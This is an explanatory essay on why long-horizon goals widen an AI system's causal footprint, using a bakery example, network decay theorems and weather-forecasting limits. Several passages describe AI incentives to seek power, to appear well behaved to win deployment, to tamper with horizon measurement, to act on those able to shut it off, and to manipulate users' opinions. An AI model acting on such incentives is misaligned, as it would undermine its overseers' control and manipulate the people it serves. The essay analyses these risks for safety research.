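# How the causal footprint of a goal widens with its time horizon

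## What a goal depends on, and over what time

The time horizon of a goal is the period over which results count towards it. A sprinter's goal has a horizon of seconds, and a forester's has a horizon of decades. Time horizons matter in AI safety because of the argument that more of the world can affect later results, so a capable agent pursuing them has reason to interfere with more of it. The argument also applies to people and firms, and is easiest to see in a small business.

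Suppose the owner of a bakery tells her manager to raise sales and will judge him by the total takings over some period. If the period is one day, the takings depend on whether the oven works, whether both assistants turn up, how much dough the night shift left, the prices on the board, the weather, and whether roadworks have closed the street. Apart from the weather, nearly all of these factors are within a few hundred metres of the till.

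Over a year, all of these still matter, and so do the landlord's rent review and the price of flour, which moves with harvests and fuel costs. A supermarket half a mile away may start baking in store. The firm in the office block opposite may have its staff work from home, or the best baker may resign.

A bakery's ten-year goal depends on whether the town's planning committee allows new housing within walking distance and where the bus company puts its stops. It also depends on changes in tastes in bread, interest rates, the minimum wage and the supply of apprentices. Some of these influences start on other continents. Some of the bakery's customers in year nine will be people who are now too young to buy bread.

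### Footprint and reach

The causal footprint of a goal consists of the parts of the world whose state can affect how well the goal turns out when someone judges it. The reach of an action consists of the parts of the world that the action changes, whether or not the goal depends on them. The two overlap, but neither contains the other. Rain is in the footprint of a bakery's sales for the day, but the manager can't change it. The dough mixer starts at three in the morning and wakes the tenant upstairs, who buys his bread elsewhere. He is within reach of the manager's actions but outside the footprint of the day's sales. If the goal covers a year instead, the noise is the same but the tenant may be in the footprint, because he can complain to the council, which can restrict baking hours.

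*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the distinction a mathematical form. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, which is a graph with a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for utility (the quantity the agent maximises), and nodes for the other variables. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could obtain more utility by choosing that variable's value. This is possible only if a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to utility after removing the arrows into the decision that carry no useful information. The set of variables that meet this condition is close to the footprint, while reach corresponds to the variables downstream of the decision. If a single chain runs from the decision through a variable to utility,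 the graph allows an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can affect its utility through that variable.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The opinions a user held beforehand affect the clicks, so the system would gain from setting them, but no choice of posts can alter opinions that already exist. The posts can change the opinions the user holds after reading, and those opinions also affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change them. They then change the objective so that the system earns reward for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the reward no longer depends on that change, so the system has no incentive to cause it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an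 earlier paper on the same diagrams, explains why the two notions need separate names. An agent may value control over something it cannot influence, but only the things it can influence help to predict what it will do.

### Three grades of dependence

A list of everything that could affect a result soon becomes too long to use, so it helps to grade the dependence. The weakest grade needs only a causal path. As *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) puts the negative case, an agent can never gain utility by intervening on a variable from which no path leads to utility. Dependence is *possible*, then, if a path from some part of the world exists and has time to reach the outcome. It is *material* if a change in that part of the world would shift the outcome by more than a stated amount, say one per cent of takings. It is *steerable* if a planner could foresee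 that shift well enough to bring it about on purpose. All three are working terms and have no settled use in the literature. (Everitt and colleagues use "material" for something else, an observation whose loss would lower the best utility the agent can attain.)

A power cut that shuts the bakery for the whole first day wipes out that day's takings. If trade is even and the customers come back the next morning, it costs about 0.3 per cent of a year's takings and less than 0.03 per cent of a decade's. The dependence is possible over all three periods, but at a threshold of one per cent it is material only over the day. A failed wheat harvest abroad may be material over a year, but a bakery manager cannot cause one. A favourable article in the local paper may also be material over a year, and a manager who knows the food writer may know roughly how to get one.

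Steerability therefore varies with the planner, while possible dependence does not. A grain trader, for example, can foresee things about flour that a baker cannot. The diagrams help mainly with the first grade because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the structure of a graph is not enough to compare the strength of different incentives, which requires numbers.

### Four things called "horizon"

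Writers on AI use "time horizon" for at least four quantities. The one relevant to a goal's causal footprint is the evaluation horizon, the time between an action and the last outcome that counts towards the goal.

How long an agent acts is separate from how far ahead its goal reaches. A baker may work for thirty years and be responsible each morning only for that morning's loaves, while signing a ten-year lease takes a minute. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, similarly notes that a series of short-horizon systems, each optimising over its own brief period, can in some cases produce a result far in the future. The report suggests thinking of the series as distinct agents, and considers it quite a bit safer than a single system with a long-horizon goal.

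Task length, by contrast, measures difficulty by the time a skilled human would need for a piece of work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a task length for each model and calls it a "time horizon". It represents the human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate, and does not indicate when anyone judges the results.

An evaluation horizon can be a number of computation steps, customers or days. A wall-clock horizon is one fixed in calendar time, such as a month. The unit matters because a fast machine fits a great many steps into a day. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also raises the possibility that a system could tamper with the way its horizon is measured, for instance by stopping and starting its own internal clock.

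### Fixed and rolling deadlines

"One month" can still mean either a fixed or a rolling deadline. Under a fixed deadline, the owner counts takings up to 31 March, so on the morning of 30 March the manager has only two days left to consider. Under a rolling deadline, the manager considers the next thirty days each morning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write both as weights on future rewards. Let *k* be the present step and *t* the step at which a reward arrives. A fixed lifetime *m* gives weight 1 to every reward with *t* < *m* and weight 0 to the rest, regardless of *k*. A constant horizon *H* gives weight 1 when *t* − *k* < *H*, so the window moves forward as *k* grows.

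A rolling horizon can keep an agent from ever carrying out its plan. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward or wait at each step, where the reward grows a little with every wait. With a rolling horizon of two steps, the agent plans to wait once and then collect a reward of 2/3. At the second step, its horizon has moved forward by one step, so waiting once more looks better than collecting now. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent waits forever and collects nothing. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on how agents should choose over many steps, gives its agents a fixed lifetime because such agents stick to their plans.

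The most common scheme in practice has no deadline. It multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a reward *n* steps away counts for γⁿ of its value. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one day, a sale 100 days off counts for 0.37 of a sale today, and a sale a year off for about 0.03. Among schemes that weight rewards by delay alone, this is the only one under which an agent never changes its plan. Lattimore and Hutter trace this result to Strotz's work of 1955.

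A second difficulty with rolling deadlines is that even a short one may not confine an agent's concerns to the near future. A manager who takes tomorrow's decisions into account has to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which is a day beyond today's. Tomorrow's decisions will in turn take account of the next day's, so the horizon keeps moving outward. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a paper on the mathematics of investment decisions, finds that the horizon is "extended into the distant future", so the moving horizon in effect vanishes. An agent that ignores its later decisions avoids this, but is left with the broken plans that Lattimore and Hutter describe.

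### The argument in six steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Influences take time to travel.
2. So more of the world can affect a later outcome than an earlier one.
3. Enough of those influences stay large.
4. A capable planner can foresee them and use them.
5. So a long-horizon goal gives the planner reasons to steer more of the world.
6. A short-horizon goal does not.

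Steps 1 and 2 are about possible dependence, step 3 is about material dependence, and step 4 is about steerable dependence. Step 6 needs separate support, because both long and short horizons could give reasons to steer widely.

The move to step 5 depends on weighing effort against benefit. Steering a distant part of the world usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, if at all. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a toy case in which an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also converts him. He then enjoys them, and each further exposure scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximises the total therefore has no reason to convert Bob if its horizon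 is a single step, but converts him if its horizon is three steps or more. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, for a simple class of such problems, if the long-run average reward after changing the person exceeds the best average available without the change, every optimal policy will exert the influence when the horizon is long enough.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* applies the same reasoning to power. A long horizon gives a system more time to gain forms of power that people are not offering it, and more time to use them. It also makes moves with initial disadvantages easier to justify, such as appearing well behaved in order to win deployment. A planner with a short-term objective has less reason to make moves that help only in the long run. This is a cautious form of step 6, in which a shorter horizon weakens the incentives but doesn't remove them. *Why might general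 intelligences have long term goals*, an online essay, gives a simpler example. A person who wants to bite the apple already in her hand has no need to gather resources first, but a machine that wants to eat apples for all eternity has a lot to prepare.

Another essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, links steps 4 and 5 more closely than most. It argues that plans in a large world keep running into unexpected events, so a system that still reaches distant goals must keep steering back towards them. On this view, being good at long-horizon tasks is nearly the same thing as wanting, in the behavioural sense of reliably steering towards an outcome. If so, a system could not have the competence of step 4 without much of the motivation in step 5.

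### Keeping a capable system to one domain

If the six steps hold, limiting a goal to one subject does little to confine an AI system with a long horizon. This matters because engineers would like a very capable system to stick to one job, and the obvious method is to give it a goal about only that job. The goal "Raise this bakery's sales over ten years" is only about selling bread, but its footprint includes the planning committee, the newspaper, the rival shop and anyone who can switch the system off. A planner good enough to see those connections has reasons to act on them, whatever its designers thought its domain was. If the same planner had to maximise only today's takings, then by step 6 it would no longer have those reasons.

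Designers could restrict the system's skills instead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that a system skilled at a particular kind of research but not at hacking or persuasion would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. It also notes that specialised systems may adapt badly when the task changes, and that a well-coordinated set of them can behave like one general agent.

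By contrast, a system with a short horizon could have broad skills but no reason to use most of them outside the bakery. A similar idea underlies the distinction Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman draw between short-term and long-term AI. How much safety a designer can expect from a short horizon depends on which steps of the argument hold. If step 3 or step 4 fails, long-horizon systems have less reason to act widely than the argument claims, so restricting the horizon adds less safety. If step 6 fails, a system with a one-day deadline can still have reasons to act far outside the bakery.

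## How dependence spreads step by step through a network

According to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, influences take time to travel, so more of the world can affect a later outcome than an earlier one. Both claims can be proved for a family of models that represent the world as a network, where what happens next at each node depends only on that node and its immediate neighbours.

Suppose the bakery buys flour from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a mill, and the mill buys from farms. Each firm adjusts once a week to its own stock and its supplier's, and nothing else connects them. A fire at the mill this week changes the wholesaler's stock next week and the bakery's the week after. If the bakery's owner counts only this week's and next week's bread, the fire, however bad it is, cannot affect the count.

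*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks of this kind in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Each node has a state and takes an action at every step. The probabilities of its next state depend on its action, its current state and its neighbours' current states, while its reward depends only on its own state and action. Each node follows a localised policy, a rule for choosing its action from its own state alone. In an epidemic, one of the paper's examples, if a healthy node has three infected neighbours and each passes on the infection with probability 0.1, the node stays healthy with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. Infections further away don't affect the node until they reach one of its neighbours.

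### Unrolling the network in time

An unrolled causal graph shows how far dependence can extend. It has a separate copy of every node for every step, with arrows from each copy to the next step's copies of the same node and its neighbours. The arrows into one node's reward at step *T* trace back one step to the node and its neighbours, and two steps to the neighbours' neighbours as well. At step 0 they have reached every node within *T* links and no others, so the reward can't depend on the starting state of any node farther away.

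Even within that radius, many things may be irrelevant. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) split each node's state into components. They list the components that enter the reward directly, then at each step back add only those that affect a component already listed. The bakery's list would include the wholesaler's stock of flour, but not its stock of dog food, unless that affected something else on the list.

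Nodes at the edge of the radius also have little time to affect the goal. Suppose a goal counts 100 rewards equally, at steps 0 to 99, each between 0 and the same maximum. A node 99 links away can change only the last reward, which is at most one per cent of the largest possible total, while a node 50 links away can change the last 50 rewards.

Benefiting from a change to a distant node takes longer than being affected by that node, because the agent's influence has to travel out and back. In this model, an action at step 0 changes the agent's own node at step 1 and a node *d* links away at step *d* + 1. The effect can return to the agent at step 2*d* + 1. With a reward at step 10 on a square grid, the footprint extends ten links and contains 221 nodes. If the agent can act only at its own node, it can benefit from changing nodes up to four links away, an area of 41 nodes. This limit does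 not apply to an agent that can act at many nodes at once.

### The bound for discounted rewards

A discount factor sets no last step, so every node with a path to the reward is in the footprint. The theorem of Qu and colleagues limits how much the distant ones can matter. Let r̄ be the largest possible reward, with 0 the smallest. Take two starting situations that agree on the states and actions of all nodes within κ links of node *i*, and differ in any way beyond that. The expected discounted totals of node *i*'s rewards then differ by at most

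r̄/(1−γ) · γ^(κ+1).

This is called the exponential decay property because each further link multiplies the bound by γ. The bound holds even if every node beyond κ links changes at once, so the combined effect of those nodes cannot exceed it, however many there are.

The proof compares the two situations step by step, with the same policies in both. Up to step κ, influence from more than κ links away has not had time to reach node *i*, so the node has the same probabilities of each state and action in both situations, and the expected rewards cancel. From step κ+1 onwards, the proof assumes that the distant difference changes the reward by r̄, the maximum, at every step. The discounted sum is r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + …, which equals the bound. The proof does not depend on how strongly neighbours affect each other.

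The largest possible total is r̄/(1−γ), so the bound is a share γ^(κ+1) of that total. The table gives the radius at which this share first falls to one per cent, and the number of nodes within that radius on a line and on a square grid. On the grid, where each node has four neighbours, the number is 2κ² + 2κ + 1.

| Discount factor γ | Radius κ in links | Nodes on a line | Nodes on a square grid |
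|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 917 | 420,445 |

With a materiality threshold of one per cent, a planner with γ = 0.5 can ignore all but 85 nodes on the grid, while a planner with γ = 0.99 may have to consider more than 400,000.

### A long horizon permits a large footprint but does not require one

Whether those 400,000 nodes matter depends on the links between them. In one example, the nodes form a line. The first keeps its state for ever, and each of the others copies its left-hand neighbour at every step. A node's reward is r̄ in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Changing the first node's starting state changes the reward of a node κ+1 links away by r̄ at every step from κ+1 onwards, and the discounted difference equals the bound exactly. Therefore, no general bound can be smaller without further assumptions.

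Most influence weakens as it passes from node to node. Qu and colleagues tested their learning method on a line of eight nodes with γ = 0.7, where only the first node can earn a reward, and only when the second is in state 1. If a node from the second to the seventh takes the right action, it is certain to enter state 1 when its right-hand neighbour is in state 1, and does so with probability 0.8 otherwise. Each of these six nodes therefore passes on a fault with probability 0.2. If the eighth node starts in the wrong state and all the nodes then act correctly, the first node's chance of a reward at step 7 falls by 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. The bound allows a loss of about eight per cent of the largest possible total reward, which is some 50,000 times the actual loss.

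The training results fit this. Qu and colleagues trained the nodes with information from radii ranging from κ = 0 to κ = 7 and found only small improvements beyond κ = 1.

In this model, the theorem therefore guarantees that a short horizon gives a small footprint, measured in links, but not that a long horizon gives a large one. Small differences can grow as they spread, as in chaotic systems, or fade, as many do in history and economics, and the bound is compatible with both. It supports steps 1 and 2 of the argument but not step 3, which claims that enough distant influences stay large.

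### Networks with short paths

The guarantee is about distance in links, but even a few links can reach many nodes. On a square grid, the number of nodes within a given radius grows roughly with the square of the radius, because different paths often lead to the same nodes. In a network where each node leads mainly to new nodes, the number multiplies at every step. If every node has ten neighbours and no two paths meet, there are 664,301 nodes within six links of a starting node, compared with 85 on the grid.

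Hubs also shorten paths. If a thousand bakeries form a ring and each is affected only by the two beside it, the farthest pair are 500 links apart. Once a single wholesaler deals with all of them, no two bakeries are more than two links apart. A central bank or a national newspaper shortens paths through an economy in much the same way.

Real social networks have short paths. In *Four Degrees of Separation* (2012), Lars Backstrom and colleagues measured the friendship network of Facebook's 721 million active users and found an average distance of 4.74 links. In such a network, a horizon of five or six steps allows possible dependence on most other nodes, and the discounted bound excludes very little. For nodes five links away, it allows an effect of up to 3 per cent of the largest possible total at γ = 0.5, 59 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 95 per cent at γ = 0.99.

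These figures are upper bounds on how far influence spreads, and a Facebook friendship may carry almost none in a given week. But they weaken the theorem's support for step 6, the claim that a short-horizon goal gives no reason to steer widely. A deadline of six steps confines the footprint to a small neighbourhood on a grid, but may not confine it at all on a network with short paths. On such a network, a designer would have to rely on weak links or on a deadline of one or two steps.

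### Without discounting

Some goals weight every step equally. The operator of a communication network, for example, usually cares about its long-run average throughput. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examines whether distant nodes still matter less under such a goal. The earlier proof no longer works because it relied on discounting to shrink effects that arrive late.

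In the line of copying nodes, the first node's effect on long-run average reward does not decay with distance. Its state eventually fixes the state of every other node for good, so it determines the average reward of a node a thousand links away as fully as that of the second node.

The 2020 paper argues for the same conclusion from computational difficulty. It builds a network in which each node picks a colour at every step and earns a reward if the colour differs from all its neighbours' colours. The highest possible average reward is 1 if and only if some colouring gives every pair of neighbours different colours. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard for three or more colours, so no known method solves every case quickly. Qu and colleagues infer that there is no hope of the decay property holding in general. The example shows that finding the best policies can be very hard,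 but it is weaker evidence about how far effects spread. Its nodes pick colours without regard to their states, and under any fixed policy a starting difference affects only immediate neighbours and disappears within three steps.

They show that decay returns if the links are weak enough. For each pair of nodes, let C_ij be the most that a change in node *j*'s current state can alter the probabilities of node *i*'s next state. It is 0 if *j* has no effect and 1 if *j* alone can determine *i*'s next state. For C_ii, the change may be in node *i*'s state, its action or both. Suppose that, for every node *i*, the values of C_ij sum over *j* to at most ρ, with ρ below 1. Then node *i*'s total undiscounted rewards in two situations that agree within κ links of *i* differ by at most r̄ρ^(κ+1)/(1−ρ).

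The proof gives each node a limit on how much its probabilities can differ between the two situations. At the start, this limit is 0 within κ links of node *i* and 1 everywhere else. At each step, a node's new limit is the sum of its own and its neighbours' old limits, each multiplied by how strongly the node it belongs to influences the node being updated. Since these strengths add up to at most ρ, no limit exceeds ρᵗ after *t* steps. Node *i*'s limit also stays at 0 for the first κ steps, so adding up r̄ρᵗ from step κ+1 onwards gives the bound.

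A node on the grid meets the condition if it and its four neighbours each have a strength of 0.15, for a total of 0.75. At 0.25 each, the total is 1.25 and the theorem does not apply. A person with 150 contacts would need an average strength below 0.7 per cent. The condition also counts a node's influence on itself, so a firm that can open or close at will breaks it even without neighbours, because the firm determines its own next state. Qu and colleagues acknowledge in the discounted-reward paper that the condition may be restrictive. It is not necessary, however, since the colouring network breaks it and still has only local dependence.

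The 2020 paper also tested a hundred randomly generated networks on a line of ten nodes and ran a similar test on a two-by-six grid. In both tests, the effect of a change fell exponentially with distance. This is good evidence about random networks, but random rules rarely copy a neighbour's state exactly. Supply chains and chains of command exist to pass on goods and orders, so they may behave more like the copying line.

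When a goal is discounted and the links are also weak, the two effects multiply, and the bound becomes r̄(γρ)^(κ+1)/(1−γρ). With γ = 0.99, discounting alone brings the bound down to one per cent of the largest possible total at a radius of 458 links. Adding weak links with ρ = 0.9 reduces that radius to 19. Weak links can keep a footprint small even when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Continuous states and wider observation

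The early theorems cover nodes with a finite list of possible states, such as infected or healthy, but prices, temperatures and stocks of flour vary continuously. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers continuous states. One of its examples is a set of coupled oscillators, a standard model of generators that must keep in step on an electricity grid. Each node's policy in the paper's model can use the states of nodes up to κ_π links away.

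Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, derive a decay bound for this wider setting. They run two copies of the network with the same random events and track the radius within which the copies still agree. At each step, the physical links carry any difference between them one link inwards, and the agents' reactions to what they observe can carry it κ_π links further. The bound therefore shrinks by a factor of γ only once every κ_π + 1 links, or γ^(1/(κ_π+1)) per link. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, but not that differences die down by themselves.

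The radius grows considerably even when policies observe only a few links away. With γ = 0.9 and policies that use only the node's own state, the bound of Wang and colleagues falls to one per cent of the largest possible difference at 44 links. If the policies use states up to four links away, it reaches that level at 219 links. For example, when a bakery manager reads about a failed harvest and orders flour the same morning, the harvest affects the bakery without first passing through the merchant, the mill and the wholesaler.

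### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that policies are localised, meaning that each uses only the states of nearby nodes, is the first to fail outside the model, because people and AI systems act on news from far away. If every policy could use the state of every node, an influence could cross the whole network in a step or two, and distance along the physical links would not limit its spread.

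The theorems also assume a fixed map with only local links. An analyst who finds a long-distance link can add it to the map, but this shortens the paths and weakens the guarantee. New links may also appear over time. Qu and colleagues report that a weaker form of decay still holds if links appear at random and long ones are exponentially rarer than short ones, but they leave open the case where links can change arbitrarily. With a capable planner, the arbitrary case is the more worrying one, because the planner could create a link on purpose, for instance by telephoning the mill.

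Finally, the rewards must have a ceiling. The proof assumes that a distant change can reduce the reward by at most r̄ at each step, so discounting shrinks the late effects. If the amount at stake instead grows by 2 per cent a step, a discount factor of 0.99 doesn't offset the growth. The discounted stakes rise by about 1 per cent a step, since 1.02 × 0.99 is about 1.01, and an influence that takes a thousand steps to arrive can matter more than one that arrives at the next step. This can happen when the goal is to maximise the value of a growing investment, but not with the bakery's daily takings, which are limited by the size of its oven.

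## Chaos and the limits of forecasting

The bounds on networks limit how large a distant influence can be, but they allow influences to grow as they travel, as happens in chaotic systems. A chaotic system, of which weather is the standard example, follows exact rules, yet small differences in its starting state grow until the outcomes have little in common. Chaos supports step 3 of the argument, that enough distant influences stay large, but it casts doubt on step 4, that a capable planner can foresee those influences and use them.

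### Why better measurements buy so little time

Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees in temperature, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees. The forecast then lasts six days. With thermometers ten times as accurate, the error starts at 0.01 degrees and the forecast lasts 9.3 days. With another tenfold improvement, it lasts 12.6 days. Each improvement adds the same 3.3 days, because an error that doubles daily takes 3.3 days to grow tenfold.

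The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures the speed of this growth. An initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after a time *t*, and an error that doubles daily has a λ of 0.69 per day. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

In the lecture notes *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*, Shukla (2026) derives this formula and stresses its logarithm. Measuring ten times more precisely always adds 2.3/λ to the length of the forecast, however precise the measurements already were. Strictly, λ is the long-run average growth rate of very small errors. A real error stops growing once the forecast is as far from the truth as a randomly chosen state would be.

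Chaos can also end. In one of Shukla's examples, three bodies with masses 3, 4 and 5 start at rest at the corners of a right-angled triangle and attract each other by gravity. While they circle one another, small differences grow at a rate of about 0.3 per unit of time. After about 64 units, the lightest body escapes and leaves the other two in a regular orbit. After that, differences grow only in proportion to time, although the remaining orbit still depends on the details of the chaotic phase.

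### How a disturbance spreads along a chain

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a disturbance grows, but not how far it has spread. Das, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2018), in *Light-cone spreading of perturbations and the butterfly effect*, measured both in a simulated chain of spins, which are arrows that can point in any direction. Each arrow turns about an axis set by its two neighbours, so influence passes only from neighbour to neighbour. They started two copies of the chain in the same random state, except for one arrow in the second copy, which they rotated by a small angle ε. They measured the disagreement *D* between the copies, averaged over about 10,000 starting states. *D* is 0 where the copies agree and 1 where their arrows are unrelated.

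At a distance of *x* sites from the rotated arrow, after a time *t*, the disagreement is roughly

D = ε² · exp[2μt(1 − (x/vt)²)],

where μ is about 0.494, close to the chain's Lyapunov exponent, and *v* is about 1.64 sites per unit of time. Setting *D* to 1 and solving for *x* gives the radius within which the two copies have become unrelated:

x = vt · √(1 − ln(1/ε)/(μt)).

For ε = 0.0001, ln(1/ε) is 9.21. At *t* = 20, μt is 9.88, so the square root is 0.26. Since *vt* is 33 sites, the radius is about 9 sites. The table gives the radius at three values of *t*, for this disturbance and for one that is 10,000 times smaller.

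| Time | Front of large influence, ε = 0.0001 | Front of large influence, ε = 0.00000001 | Edge of influence, *vt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 sites | none yet | 33 sites |
| 40 | 48 sites | 17 sites | 66 sites |
| 80 | 115 sites | 96 sites | 131 sites |

At the edge, *D* is only ε², so the disturbance is about as small there as it was at the start, and it falls away sharply farther out. The edge corresponds roughly to possible dependence, and the front to material dependence with a demanding threshold. The edge moves at the same speed for any size of disturbance, but the front starts later for a smaller one. By the formula, the front ends up a fixed distance behind the edge, about 15 sites for the larger disturbance and 31 for the smaller. Because this distance stays fixed as the edge moves outward, the disturbance eventually changes almost everything it can reach completely.

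These figures are approximate. The formula fits very small disturbances well at all distances, but it fits disturbances of finite size only near the edge, because *D* levels off at 1. The radius of 9 sites at *t* = 20 is therefore the least certain. The result also depends on how far apart interacting arrows can be. Das and colleagues expect a similar pattern if arrows interact with slightly more distant neighbours, but say it may not hold for long-range interactions.

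In the same study, Das and colleagues also measured how well the starting direction of one arrow predicts the later direction of another. This correlation weakens with time and takes four times as long to spread twice as far, whereas the disturbance takes only twice as long. Rotating one arrow soon changes every arrow over a wide region, but someone who knows only that arrow's direction can predict almost nothing about where the distant ones will point. Predicting the change, and so steering it, would require precise knowledge of all the arrows in between.

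### The edges of a regional forecast

Regional weather models show the same spread of influence. They calculate the weather over part of the globe in fine detail and take the conditions at the edges from a coarser model of a larger area. Errors at the edges then spread inwards. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Lateral Boundary Conditions*, a set of lecture notes, describes a 1993 study by Treadon and Petersen, who ran a model several times with the edges at different distances from the area they wanted to forecast. The closer the edges were, the larger the forecast error.

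The influence of the domain's edges also grows with lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. Nutter, Stensrud and Xue (2004), in *Effects of Coarsely Resolved and Temporally Interpolated Lateral Boundary Conditions*, describe an experiment by Du and Tracton with an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts with slightly different inputs. As time passed, differences at the edges contributed more to the spread among the forecasts, and differences in the starting state contributed less. A forecaster who wants to look further ahead therefore needs a larger domain or very good information about what will cross its edges.

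Some of the influence that spreads through a computer model of the weather comes from the numerical calculation itself. In 1990, Vukicevic and Errico ran two simulations of Europe and northern Africa that differed only in the conditions at the edges of the region. After six hours, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure about five kilometres up, differed by more than five metres over much of the region, even far from the edges. The wind could not have carried the difference that far. The Wisconsin notes attribute it to numerical noise, to gravity waves (ripples in the air that travel faster than the wind), or to both. Numerical noise can spread by at least one grid point per calculation step, which is 750 kilometres an hour with points 25 kilometres apart and two-minute steps. The experiment shows how fast the edges can affect a model, but if much of the difference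 was noise, it overstates how fast distant weather affects local weather.

*Intrinsic Dynamics of the Eta regional model* (Chomé, Vannitsem and Nicolis, 2002) tested domains of five sizes with the conditions at the edges held constant. On a domain about 2,200 kilometres across, runs with different starting states settled into the same weather, apart from the daily cycle. On domains more than 6,500 kilometres across, the runs drifted apart, as in a chaotic system. Large domains have room for the travelling highs and lows of the middle latitudes, whose typical wavelength is about 4,000 kilometres. On a small domain, nearly all changes in the weather come from outside.

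A larger domain does not always give a better forecast, however. When Chomé and colleagues updated the edges every six hours from a global forecast, the smallest domain had the lowest error after 48 hours and the middle sizes had the highest. The test used only 15 summer dates, but the result makes sense because the small domain was closely tied to a global model that had already forecast the weather in the rest of the world.

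### The two-week limit

Global models have no edges, so their errors come from the starting state and from the model itself. Charney and colleagues found in 1966 that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and they estimated by extrapolation that forecasts stop being useful after about two weeks.

In 1969, Edward Lorenz gave the limit a different basis. In his model, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms, then spread to the larger features. If the first improvement in the fineness of measurement adds five days to the forecast, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds ten days. With a single Lyapunov exponent, by contrast, each tenfold improvement adds the same number of days. Lorenz's mechanism would make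 the two-week limit a property of the atmosphere and not just of the instruments. But his model left out important processes, including friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms, as he later acknowledged.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two modern global models in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018) and again found a limit of about two weeks. Penn State, where Zhang worked, said forecasts were reliable for nine to ten days and could gain another four to five. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. The team answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) that the gain would be five days at best, with a nearly perfect model and a starting error cut to a tenth of its present size. If errors grew at a single rate, gaining five days from a tenfold cut in the starting error would imply that errors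 double about every day and a half.

### Starting states found with hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model that takes two past states of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. They ran a forecast for a date in 2020 and compared it with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. They first fitted two days of weather, then extended the period in stages.

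They did this for 732 forecasts, two for every day of the year, fitting each to 14 days of weather. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and never by less than 77 per cent. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted each forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface had statistically detectable skill to 33 days and practically useful skill to 27.5 days. The adjustments were typically no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

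The method finds the starting states with hindsight, using the weather that the forecast is meant to predict. The average adjustment could be applied in advance, but adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the benefit came from adjustments specific to one date. The 33-day figure also covers almost exactly the period that Vonich and Hakim had fitted. They regard their result as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone can find them in time for a real forecast.

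It is also unclear how much of the adjustment corrects the starting state and how much compensates for faults in GraphCast. In a test of this, a second machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, started from the same 732 adjusted states. Its error at four days fell by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of this gap may be due to differences between the models, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states that GraphCast uses and has a finer grid. But a large part of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

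Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small features may affect large ones only weakly, in which case Lorenz's mechanism would matter less than forecasters have assumed. The version of GraphCast they used cannot test this because its grid spacing of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, is too coarse to represent small features. The study weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit on forecasting large weather systems, but it does not show that anyone can forecast a month ahead.

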